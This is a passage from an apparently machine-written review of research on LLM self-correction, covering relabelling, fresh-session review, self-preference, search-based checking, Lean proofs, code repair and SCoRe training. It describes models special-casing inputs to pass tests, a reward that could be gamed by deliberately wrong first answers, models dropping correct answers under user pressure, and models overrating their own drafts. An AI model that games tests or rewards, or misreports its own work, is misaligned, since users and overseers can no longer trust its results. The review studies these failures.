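At least one outside label produced a significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations, or nine after correcting for the number of comparisons. In each of the ten, the best label raised the success rate by 23 to 93 points. Models that already flagged most of the errors had less room to improve.

The repeated copy also shows the model which claim to look at, so Chen and colleagues tested whether repetition alone would help. With Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning raised the success rate only from 16.7 to 23.3 percent. Instructions to distrust its earlier thoughts didn't help much either and gave success rates of 0 to 23.3 percent.

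Other controls make it less clear that an outside source is what matters. Putting the repeated claim in plain brackets, or in a wrapper with no stated source, raised the rate to between 33.3 and 40.0 percent. The memory block reached 70.0 percent, but an otherwise identical block with a nonsense word in place of "memory" reached only 30.0 percent, so the label's wording mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues conclude that models need to treat a claim as a separate object that they can name and reject, which the researchers call *addressability*.

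Flagging more errors didn't produce more right answers. Even when the wrong claim appeared only in its own reasoning, Qwen gave the right final answer 76.7 percent of the time, usually by silently reworking the problem. With the memory label, this rose to 80.0 percent. Llama flagged the error far more often with the same label, but its share of right mathematics answers fell from 70.0 to 56.7 percent. None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant, but with 30 problems the test could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss.

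The source of a claim can still affect the answer under other conditions. On problems it had originally solved correctly, Qwen adopted a false claim about 83 percent of the time when the claim was inserted into its own reasoning, but at most 3.3 percent of the time when it came from outside. However, telling Qwen to trust the memory block and not verify it raised the rate for outside claims to 70 percent.

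Chen and colleagues describe relabelling as a way to study the problem rather than fix it, because someone must already have found the wrong claim before relabelling it. They also note that they selected cases where models had failed, used small samples, and tested only tasks with easily verified answers. The main test relabelled only wrong claims, so it doesn't show whether relabelling would also lead models to reject correct ones.

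### Reviewing in a fresh session

A loop can present a whole draft to the model as outside text without first locating its errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) does this by starting a new session that contains only the draft and a request to review it. The reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the draft, including earlier decisions that might lead it to accept a mistake.

Song used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions, three times each. The score is again F1, which combines precision and recall. The effect size is the fresh session's average advantage in the first run, divided by the standard deviation of that advantage. The p-values compare averages over all usable runs.

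| Review | F1, first run | F1, all usable runs | Effect size, first run | p-value, all usable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, draft only | 37.2% | 28.6% | – | – |
| Same session | 25.7% | 27.1% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Fresh session, draft and original request | 23.8% | 23.8% | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| Second review in the same session | 18.7% | 21.7% | 0.72 | 0.004 |

The first version of the paper relied on the first run, in which the fresh session did significantly better than all three alternatives. Song later excluded one of the same-session runs because its records could not be verified as genuine model output. The revised analysis supports only the narrower conclusion that a second review works better in a fresh session than in the original one. It doesn't show the same for a single review.

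Language complicates even the narrower result, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh-session reviews were in English. Claude may review better in English, but the scoring program relied partly on comparing the wording of each finding with Korean descriptions of the errors, which would lower the English reviews' scores. The results cover only one model, and the errors were again planted.

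Unlike the tests by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues, this test penalised false alarms. In the fresh session, 31.5 percent of the reported faults matched planted errors, compared with 26.2 percent in the single same-session review and 21.0 percent in the repeated one. Repeating the review in the same session appears to have added mostly false alarms.

### Do models favour their own text?

A model may recognise that a draft has faults and still judge it too generously. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this in six models of that period by subtracting the true quality of each model's outputs from the scores it gave them. The gap generally widened over ten rounds of refinement. A human rater also scored 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models on a 25-point scale. GPT-4 overrated its first versions by 8.1 points and its tenth revisions by 14.6, though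 the rater found no measurable improvement.

In one example, the source text describes four-month-old mice that no longer have diabetes. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Its second revision changed this to "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", which is no more accurate. GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

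The same thing happened when the models had to include about 30 given words in a text. About 40 percent of GPT-4's first drafts included every word, compared with about 2 percent of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 then had trouble finding the few words it had missed, and both models greatly overstated their progress.

These results don't prove that the models favoured their own work. Xu and colleagues measured how much a model overrated its own text, without subtracting how much it overrated text by others, so a model that overrated all text would also seem biased towards its own. Their loop also kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. That rule tends to select overrated revisions, so the measured overrating would grow even if the scoring errors were random.

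Newer tests use other models' text as a control. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model preferred its own answer when a competitor's was better. They then replaced the model's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the model just could not judge hard questions, it should prefer the third model's answer about as often as it had preferred its own.

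Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference. On a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B preferred its own inferior answers 35.5 percent of the time, only 0.3 points more often than it preferred other models' inferior answers. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the rate was 65.4 percent and the gap was 23.3 points. This gap tended to be larger in stronger models, although the models tested were mostly from 2024.

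Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models judge whether code would pass individual tests, and ran the tests to get the right answers. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that it passed if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. Overall, 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so its high ratio concerns a small share of them.

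This result could also have come from strong models making only errors that are hard to spot. To test for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how often 12 judges had assessed it correctly. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest groups, 7.4 in the next, and zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect. In a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, and its confidence interval was consistent with no bias.

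The remaining bias may not be favouritism. If GPT-5 misinterprets a programming problem when writing code, it may misinterpret it the same way when judging that code. A loop would still stop too early. Hiding who wrote the code wouldn't help, but using a checker that makes different mistakes might. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

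### Revising or answering again

Tao and colleagues compared revising an answer with answering the same question again from scratch. They ran both methods ten times with each of five models. They scored mathematics by the percentage of right answers, and film reviews by the average squared error in guessing the reviewer's rating, where lower is better.

| Model | Mathematics, new answer | Mathematics, revised | Film ratings, new answer | Film ratings, revised |
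|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8% | 74.2% | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 76.7% | 76.2% | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 79.2% | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.9% | 1.59 | 2.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | 95.4% | 1.81 | 1.96 |

In mathematics, four of the five models did about as well when revising as when answering afresh, and Claude did significantly worse when revising. On film ratings, all five did worse when revising. On a third test, about the order of events in time, only Claude gained significantly from revising, scoring 54.8 percent compared with 53.0 percent when answering afresh, although the paper states that no model made a significant gain.

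Similar accuracy alone doesn't prove that models do the same thing when they revise as when they answer afresh, but their explanations also suggest this. The models' revised explanations were closer in meaning to their typical fresh explanations than their original explanations were. People's explanations didn't shift in this way.

This also affects how to read the finding that models changed their wrong mathematics answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones. A model that just answered the questions again would also change its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because its answers are likely to vary more on questions it finds hard. Some of the apparent error detection may therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

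The people in the study received the same instructions as the models and, like them, no new information. They improved on all three tasks. Their average squared error on film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00, and their accuracy in ordering events rose from 38.2 to 40.0 percent. They changed fewer answers than the models did, and a larger share of their changes helped.

People could also improve most of the models' answers. The models tended to revise any answer towards the one they would have given themselves, which improved answers from weaker sources and worsened answers from equal or stronger ones. This suggests that the problem was how the models revised, rather than the quality of the original answers. However, the human participants were non-expert crowd workers, and some may have been careless at first. A second look would then help them more than it would help a model whose first answer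 was already the best it could produce.

Whether the models failed at detecting errors or at correcting them depended on the task and the model, so no single remedy would fix both problems. On film ratings, the models were only 0.9 to 1.6 times as likely to revise a wrong rating as a right one, so they could barely detect which ratings were wrong. In mathematics, the weaker models often failed to find the right answer even when told that theirs was wrong.

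### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence that it matters who appears to have made an error is strongest for planted errors that are easy to fix. Models do better on these errors when they are presented as someone else's, and extra knowledge can't explain the improvement because the errors are just as difficult. For real errors, lack of knowledge seems to matter more, since the models Tsui tested corrected at most about one in nine of their own errors even when a user appeared to have made them. Those models were small, though, and stronger ones might do better.

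A model that approves its own wrong answer may favour its own text, or it may repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake. Roytburg and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by limiting the comparison to other models that had given the same wrong answer. The results were similar but less precise, which suggests that some real preference remains.

A stronger test than any of these experiments would collect real errors from two models on the same problems and show each model both sets, sometimes as its own reply and sometimes as outside text. It would also include correct answers to measure false alarms, and score the final corrected versions. If models overlook errors mainly because the text is presented as their own, presenting it as outside text should help them catch errors from both sets. If the main cause is that a model repeats its original misunderstanding when it checks,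 it should keep missing its own errors however they are labeled but catch many of the other model's.

Most of them also concern wrong statements, which someone can quote, relabel or attribute to another speaker, whereas an omission leaves no text to relabel. Song planted one omission in each of the 30 texts. The fresh session found 19 percent of them, and the single same-session review found 20 percent. The fresh reviewer that also had the original request found only 13 percent, even though it could have used the request to see what the text should contain.

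## Checks that bring in outside information

If a model misses an error because it doesn't know some fact, rereading the draft won't supply the fact, but an outside check might. From the most to the least reliable, the usual checks are:

| Check | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or complete set of tests | Whether the work is right, and often where it fails | The formal statement or the tests may not match what the user wanted |
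| Partial tests | Whether the work is right in some cases | A wrong program can pass |
| Retrieved documents | Facts the model lacked | The search can miss the right passage, or the model can ignore it |
| Another model | A second opinion, with different weaknesses | It can share the error or report one that isn't there |
| A user who says only "wrong" | The fact that there is a fault | It doesn't locate the fault, and the user may be mistaken |

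### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, so a plausible but invalid argument won't pass however often a model submits it. When a step fails, Lean returns an error message for that step, which a loop can send back to the model.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code, and two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean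 Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement expressing full confidence in the proof. Nobody could read that much code in a day, but with a proof checker, people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture and that the code adds no extra assumptions.

Alpöge describes guiding the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The final check doesn't show how much of the proof came from Claude revising drafts that Lean had rejected.

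### Repairing a program from its test results

If the draft is code, the loop can run it. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers.

1. The model writes a draft that sorts the list and returns the last number but one.
2. A program runs the draft on the tests. For the list 3, 5, 5 the answer should be 3, but the draft returns 5.
3. The model receives the code and the failed test, and explains that the draft counts the second 5 as a separate value.
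4. The model rewrites the function to remove duplicates before sorting, and the program runs all the tests again.

Only the second step brings in outside information. The model writes the explanation itself, and that explanation can be wrong even when the test result is right.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared this cycle with writing the same number of programs from scratch. Both methods could use the tests, either to guide repairs or to pick out a fresh program that passed. On 300 problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises and competition problems, GPT-4's pass rate with ten drafts and one repair of each was 1.05 times its pass rate with 20 fresh programs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that with 22 fresh programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that having more drafts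 raises the chance that one is close enough to a correct program for a repair to work. The overall pattern was the same when they counted all the generated text, including the explanations.

The explanations turned out to be a weak point. Sixteen participants explained the faults in 40 failing programs by GPT-4, with two people working on each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation, and another 25 from each of two explanations of its own. The share of repairs that passed the tests was:

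| Problems | GPT-4's explanations | People's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview level | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition level | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the participants' explanations. Better explanations from another model also helped GPT-3.5, which gained little from its own on APPS but beat both self-repair and fresh sampling when given GPT-4's. These models date from 2023, and later ones write and explain code much better, so the exact ratios are now mainly of historical interest.

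### Passing the tests without solving the task

In this experiment, the loop used every test that decided whether a program was correct, so a program that passed was correct by definition. Olausson and colleagues point out that software developers seldom have such complete tests. In the example above, the faulty first draft would pass if none of the tests contained a repeated number. A model given the tests could also add a special case that returns 3 for the list 3, 5, 5 and leave the fault in place for every other list.

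Suppose each attempt has a chance $c$ of being correct and a chance $w$ of being wrong but passing anyway. If the loop stops at the first pass, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

$$\frac{w}{c+w}$$

Suppose 3 percent of all attempts are wrong but pass the check. On an easy task, where 60 percent of attempts are correct, about 5 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. On a hard task, where 2 percent of attempts are correct, 60 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. Allowing more attempts makes a pass more likely but doesn't reduce this share. A loop also tends to run longest on hard tasks, where the share is higher.

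The formula assumes the attempts are independent. If the model sees which tests it failed, $w$ may rise from one attempt to the next, because the model can fit its program to those tests. Developers can detect this by hiding some tests from the loop, much as Brach and colleagues did with some of their questions when they tested summaries.

### CRITIC and the search engine

Most factual claims don't come with tests, so a loop has to look them up. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) built a loop that does this with a search engine. The model answers a question step by step. It then writes a search query about its answer, and the system returns an extract of up to 400 characters from the top page. After up to seven of these exchanges, the model states whether the answer is plausible and true, and writes a corrected one. The loop allows three corrections and stops early if the answer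 stays the same twice in a row.

The table gives ChatGPT's scores for overlap with the correct answer on three sets of 500 questions:

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 |
| Majority vote among ten answers | 65.4 | 81.3 | 47.0 |
| Searching while answering | 64.8 | 69.8 | 50.2 |
| CRITIC without search | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 |
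| CRITIC | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 |

The loop improved on the first answer by an average of 7.7 points with search. Without search, it gained 2.3 points, about as much as a majority vote did.

This comparison gives the model access to search only during revision, which Kamoi and colleagues consider unfair. The row for searching while answering is a better baseline, and CRITIC beat it on all three datasets. When Gou and colleagues used CRITIC to revise the answers written with search, the scores rose to 72.2 on AmbigNQ and 81.8 on TriviaQA but stayed at about 50 on HotpotQA. Searching to check a particular answer can therefore improve answers that were already written with search, but it doesn't always.

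CRITIC also checks mathematical programs by running them, but here the tool mattered less. ChatGPT's accuracy on three sets of problems rose from 72.5, 82.0 and 75.0 percent to 78.2, 83.3 and 89.0 percent. Without the results of running the programs, accuracy was still 77.0, 82.0 and 87.0 percent. Running a program reveals a crash, but if the program finishes and prints a wrong number, the model still has to recognise the error.

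In a third test, the loop used a toxicity scorer to make text less offensive. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 19.2 to 4.0 percent with the scorer, but rose to 22.3 percent when ChatGPT judged the text instead. The same scorer provided the feedback and measured the final result, so the improvement may be smaller by another measure.

### Chain-of-Verification

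*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for a model to check facts without outside information. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test its claims, answers them, and revises the draft to match those answers. In one example, the draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, the model answers Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, so both names should come off the list.

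In the best versions, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, so it can't copy the draft's mistakes. This resembles reviewing in a fresh session, but with narrower questions. Only about 17 percent of the names Llama 65B put on such lists were correct, but it answered about 70 percent of the separate questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues link this to a tendency to agree with whatever fact the question contains.

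On biographies, the share of facts that a checking program found to be supported rose from 55.9 to 71.4 percent, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the two gives a drop from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 supported facts, and from roughly 7.3 to 3.5 unsupported ones. The method worked mainly by removing false claims, and probably removed a few true ones too. If the text also has to stay complete, the loop would need a separate check for what the revision dropped.

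The method can't correct a fact the model gets wrong in both the draft and the separate answer. On very rare facts, a system that searched the web did better. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises the same objection for engineering, where facts are specialised and change often, and combines the method with document retrieval.

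### Later tests of both methods

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Tie, Yuan and colleagues tested both methods on about 100 questions from each of several collections and averaged the results over several models. They also tested Reflexion, a loop in which the model writes a reflection on its previous attempt before trying again.

| Method | HotpotQA | CommonSenseQA | School mathematics |
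|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 80.8 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| Step-by-step answer | 83.3 | 78.0 | 92.0 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 83.0 | 78.5 | 92.2 |
| CRITIC | – | 81.8 | 77.5 |
| Reflexion without tools | 69.5 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Reflexion with tools | 88.0 | 82.2 | 89.9 |

Chain-of-Verification improved on the plain answer in two of these columns, but a single step-by-step answer did about as well in all three. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 18.6 to 37.4 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the low baseline suggests that the models had trouble with the answer format, and the checking steps may have helped with the format as well as the science.

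Reflexion provides the clearest evidence that tools matter, since it lost accuracy on all three sets without them and gained accuracy with them. But tools don't guarantee an improvement, as CRITIC lost 9 points on school mathematics even with one. Gou and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.7 points for ChatGPT on the same kind of problem.

### When the evidence doesn't change the answer

A retrieved document helps only if the model opens it, finds the right passage and acts on it. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested these steps separately in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They collected wrong answers that models had given from memory, put each one back into the conversation as an earlier answer, and varied the evidence the model received.

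When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents containing the answer, but accuracy rose by only about half a point. The agents often didn't open the right page even when the researchers placed it at the top of the first results. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt helped much more, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, a small open model by Nvidia, compared with an uninformative passage. These last tests used only about 25 questions for each model. Even with the passage in its prompt, Nemotron searched until it ran out of turns and gave no answer in 19 of 51 attempts.

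A model's earlier wrong answer can also make it less likely to use correct information. In a larger test without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave models passages that contained the correct answer. Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 points lower when its wrong answer had been stated confidently earlier in the conversation. A loop could avoid some of this loss by giving the model the question and the passage without the old answer, then comparing the two answers. Chain-of-Verification similarly leaves out the old answer when the model answers its verification questions.

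Another round of checking can make results worse even when documents are available. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a validation step changed 37 verdicts on factual claims when the system searched full document collections; 20 of these changes did harm, 6 helped and 11 made no difference. With smaller collections selected around the reference evidence, the step made 10 harmful changes and 5 helpful ones.

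### Another model as the checker

A second model may know things the first does not and make different mistakes. It is most useful when it can also inspect evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a verifier that reviews what an agent saw on screen. In one case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2 percent, but the paper the agent had opened gave 2.8 percent. The verifier caught the error, which a person could easily have missed.

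Like the judges of clinical notes, such checkers are weak at detecting omissions. A revised version of *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave six models an image and a flawed chain of reasoning about it. Depending on the model, they detected 70 to 94 percent of contradictions and 50 to 88 percent of invented details, but only 30 to 68 percent of omissions.

Another model's comments can improve a revision. In *ToolRM* (2025), a small Qwen model wrote calls to software tools and revised them after a critic of the same size commented. An untrained critic raised accuracy by 9.4 points, and training the critic added another 2.0. The critic reasoned at length before commenting, but the model writing the calls did not, so some of the gain may have come from the extra reasoning.

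### Olympiad proofs checked by the same model

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems, each of which requires a full proof. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that contributed to a silver-medal result in 2024, wrote its proofs in Lean. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, instead used a loop that works in ordinary mathematical language:

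1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer and to admit if the solution is incomplete.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. The same model, now prompted as a strict grader, checks every step and writes a bug report. It labels each fault as a critical error, which breaks the proof, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.
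4. An optional review removes false alarms from the report.
5. The model revises the solution using the report, and the loop returns to the third step.
6. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious faults keep appearing.

With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from 2025. Without it, only scores are available, not counts of solved problems. The independent evaluator MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and select the best. These scored 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 percent respectively, equivalent to about 1.9, 1.3 and 2.3 complete solutions.

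The comparison is inexact because Huang and Yang reran the whole loop until it produced a solution, and they don't match its total computation to that of the 32 attempts. Gemini's first solutions to two problems also used hints, such as a suggestion to try induction, though later runs succeeded without hints by using more computation. A test by MathArena gives stronger support. It ran the loop independently with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university contest held after Huang and Yang had published their code. The loop scored 94.5 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the model alone.

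Huang and Yang turned off web search, code and all other tools, so no outside information entered this loop. By the definition used here, it is intrinsic self-correction, and one of its clearest successes. One likely reason is that a proof, like a logical formula, contains most of what a checker needs. Another is that the loop let Gemini reason for longer. It almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, and the limit reset at every later step.

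Repeated checking also helps, but how much depends on why the checker misses an error. If each check independently has a 30 percent chance of missing a flaw, five checks will all miss it only $0.3^5$, or 0.24 percent, of the time. But if the model misses the flaw because it misunderstands the problem, it may miss it all five times. Requiring a proof to pass all five checks also means rejecting some correct proofs. If each check independently has a 10 percent chance of rejecting a correct proof, only $0.9^5$, or 59 percent, of correct proofs pass on the first try. The review of the bug report is meant to reduce such false alarms.

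All three models failed on the sixth problem. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that every tile in a grid must lie on one side or the other of certain empty squares. A tile can extend across both sides, so Lean would have rejected that step.

### A user who says only "wrong"

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* measures how much a user's remark adds at different levels of detail. The researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a model introduce one error into each. They did this once for each of four types of error. In one example, the error removes the condition from an instruction to delete inactive accounts, so it deletes every account.

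The model also wrote three short replies in the style of a user. One gave the fix, one described the problem, and one just said that the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers, and a third model judged whether each error was gone:

| Reply | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
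| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the models only that an answer was wrong added 3.4 points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller one, about a third of what the full fix added in each case. The middle two rows come from smaller samples of 400 answers. The paper's text gives different figures for Qwen, 42.7 percent without feedback and 77.9 percent with the fix, but the gain is large either way.

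For claims that reversed cause and effect, telling Gemini "wrong" even seemed to lower its repair rate, from 84.8 to 79.6 percent, though with about 100 examples the drop may be chance. The word provides little information unless there are few possible answers. It reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question and leaves three choices on a question with four options, but in a long program the fault could still be almost anywhere.

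Gemini fixed 85.0 percent of the omissions without any feedback, far more than earlier results on missing content would suggest. The researchers had removed details that the answer needed to be correct, safe or usable, so the gap was often noticeable from the remaining text, whereas a trial summary that leaves out a side effect gives no sign of the omission.

The same study's gains on real conversations are less certain because the automatic judge agreed only weakly with human annotators there. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

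A loop can also discard a correct revision that was made with feedback. For cases where Gemini fixed the fault only when it had feedback, the researchers asked a stronger model to judge whether the revision with feedback or the one without was better. The judge chose the revision that fixed the fault 54.6 percent of the time for planted errors and 34 percent of the time for cases from real conversations. Revisions without feedback changed the style more, which may have swayed the judge. A loop that keeps whichever version a judge prefers should therefore first check whether each version fixes the fault the user reported.

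Users can be mistaken too. In one of Pagadala and colleagues' tests, a user insisted on a wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, although the passages in the prompt contained the right one. Accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss, an open model by OpenAI. On the questions gpt-oss no longer answered correctly, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the user's claim.

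## Training models to check and revise

The loops described so far don't change the model, so they depend on its existing ability to check and revise. Developers can also try to train that ability. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example texts. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own attempts, and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Fine-tuning a model to imitate corrections doesn't necessarily teach it to correct, though it seems the obvious choice because wrong answers and their corrections are easy to collect.

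### Why imitating corrections fails

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics using two sets of examples. One contained the model's own successful revisions, and the other paired its wrong answers with right ones. They also tried a larger version of each set that included cases where the first and revised answers were both right. The last row of the table shows SCoRe, the method they developed instead. The repair and damage rates are calculated from their published figures.

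| Training | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful revisions and right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pairs and right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
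| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

After training on successful revisions alone, the model changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Every example had shown a wrong answer becoming right, so the model had not been taught when to leave an answer alone. When right answers were added to the training pairs, revision no longer corrected answers or made them worse. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to write one good answer and then barely change it.

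The other problem is *distribution shift*. A model that trains on a fixed collection of errors learns to fix those errors, which may differ from the ones it makes itself. In a programming test, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8 percent of another model's faulty programs after training on pairs, up from 47.3 percent before. But when it revised its own programs after this training, its accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

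### SCoRe's two stages

Reinforcement learning avoids the shift because the model practises on its current errors, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't widen, and the model soon stopped changing its answer. On the training problems, leaving a right first answer alone earns as much reward as correcting a wrong one, so the model has no particular reason to learn to correct its answers.

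SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, has the model answer each problem twice. Between the attempts, the model receives a notice that there might be an error and an instruction to correct any it finds. The wording is the same for every problem, whether or not the first answer is right. During training, a program compares both answers with the correct one.

In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward. If $r_2$ is 1 for a right second answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model maximises the average of

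$$r_2 - \beta D$$

where $D$ measures how far its first attempts have drifted from the untrained model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. This holds the first attempt steady, so the model can earn more only by revising better.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. Leaving out a smaller penalty for drift, the total is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$$

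Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, rebuilt the method with $\alpha = 10$, which gives these totals:

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |

The bonus heavily penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. It also rewards correcting an error more than answering correctly both times, so a model could increase its reward by giving a wrong first answer and then fixing it. SCoRe's first answers in mathematics improved, so this evidently didn't happen there. But Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing this exploit with a different reward that also gives extra credit for some corrections.

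On 500 mathematics problems, SCoRe's revisions corrected 29 answers and spoiled 7, a net improvement of 4.4 points. Kumar and colleagues' headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between this improvement and the 11.2 points the untrained model lost by revising. SCoRe's accuracy after revision was 11.8 points higher than the untrained model's first-answer accuracy, and 7.4 of those points came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning on a single answer reached 61.8 percent, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's accuracy after revision.

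The programming result is better evidence of learned revision. On HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, SCoRe's first answers were slightly worse than the untrained model's, but revision raised accuracy from 52.4 to 64.6 percent. It fixed 25 incorrect programs and broke 5 correct ones. In mathematics, omitting the first stage of training cut the gain from revision to 2.2 points, and omitting the bonus cut it to 2.6. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds might not help as much.

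### Standing by a right answer

Later methods also train the model on its own drafts. *PAG* (2025) changes when the model revises. The model first judges its answer and writes a second one only if it judged the first wrong. This largely prevented the collapse, which SCoRe had only reduced. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) applies two-attempt training to writing code that reproduces a chart. Its first stage has the model write several revisions of the same draft, and its second trains the draft and the revision together.

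A model that revises well when left alone may still give up a right answer when someone argues against it. Abbasloo and Cheng tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. SCoRe raised its average first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks from 53.3 to 55.3 percent. They then gave each version of the model the same first answers, and the same arguments against them by Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Kept a right answer against a wrong argument | Accepted a right argument | Right at the end |
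|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.6% | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| SCoRe | 26.9% | 98.4% | 51.6% |
| Self-Disagreement | 78.0% | 73.4% | 66.4% |

The untrained model and the SCoRe version accepted nearly every correct argument, but when the argument was wrong, they still gave up a correct answer about 70 percent of the time. The third version comes from Abbasloo and Cheng's method, in which the model answers, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges the argument and answers again. Training rewards correct answers and correct judgments of the argument. Training the model against a larger model's arguments worked no better than training it against its own, and challenges unrelated to the answer gave less than half the gain.

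SCoRe's training did not include opposing arguments, so this test doesn't contradict its original results. Self-Disagreement also has a drawback, since the model rejected about a quarter of the correct arguments. In a refinement loop, some of those arguments would be feedback from a user who had found a real fault.

### Revision inside the reasoning

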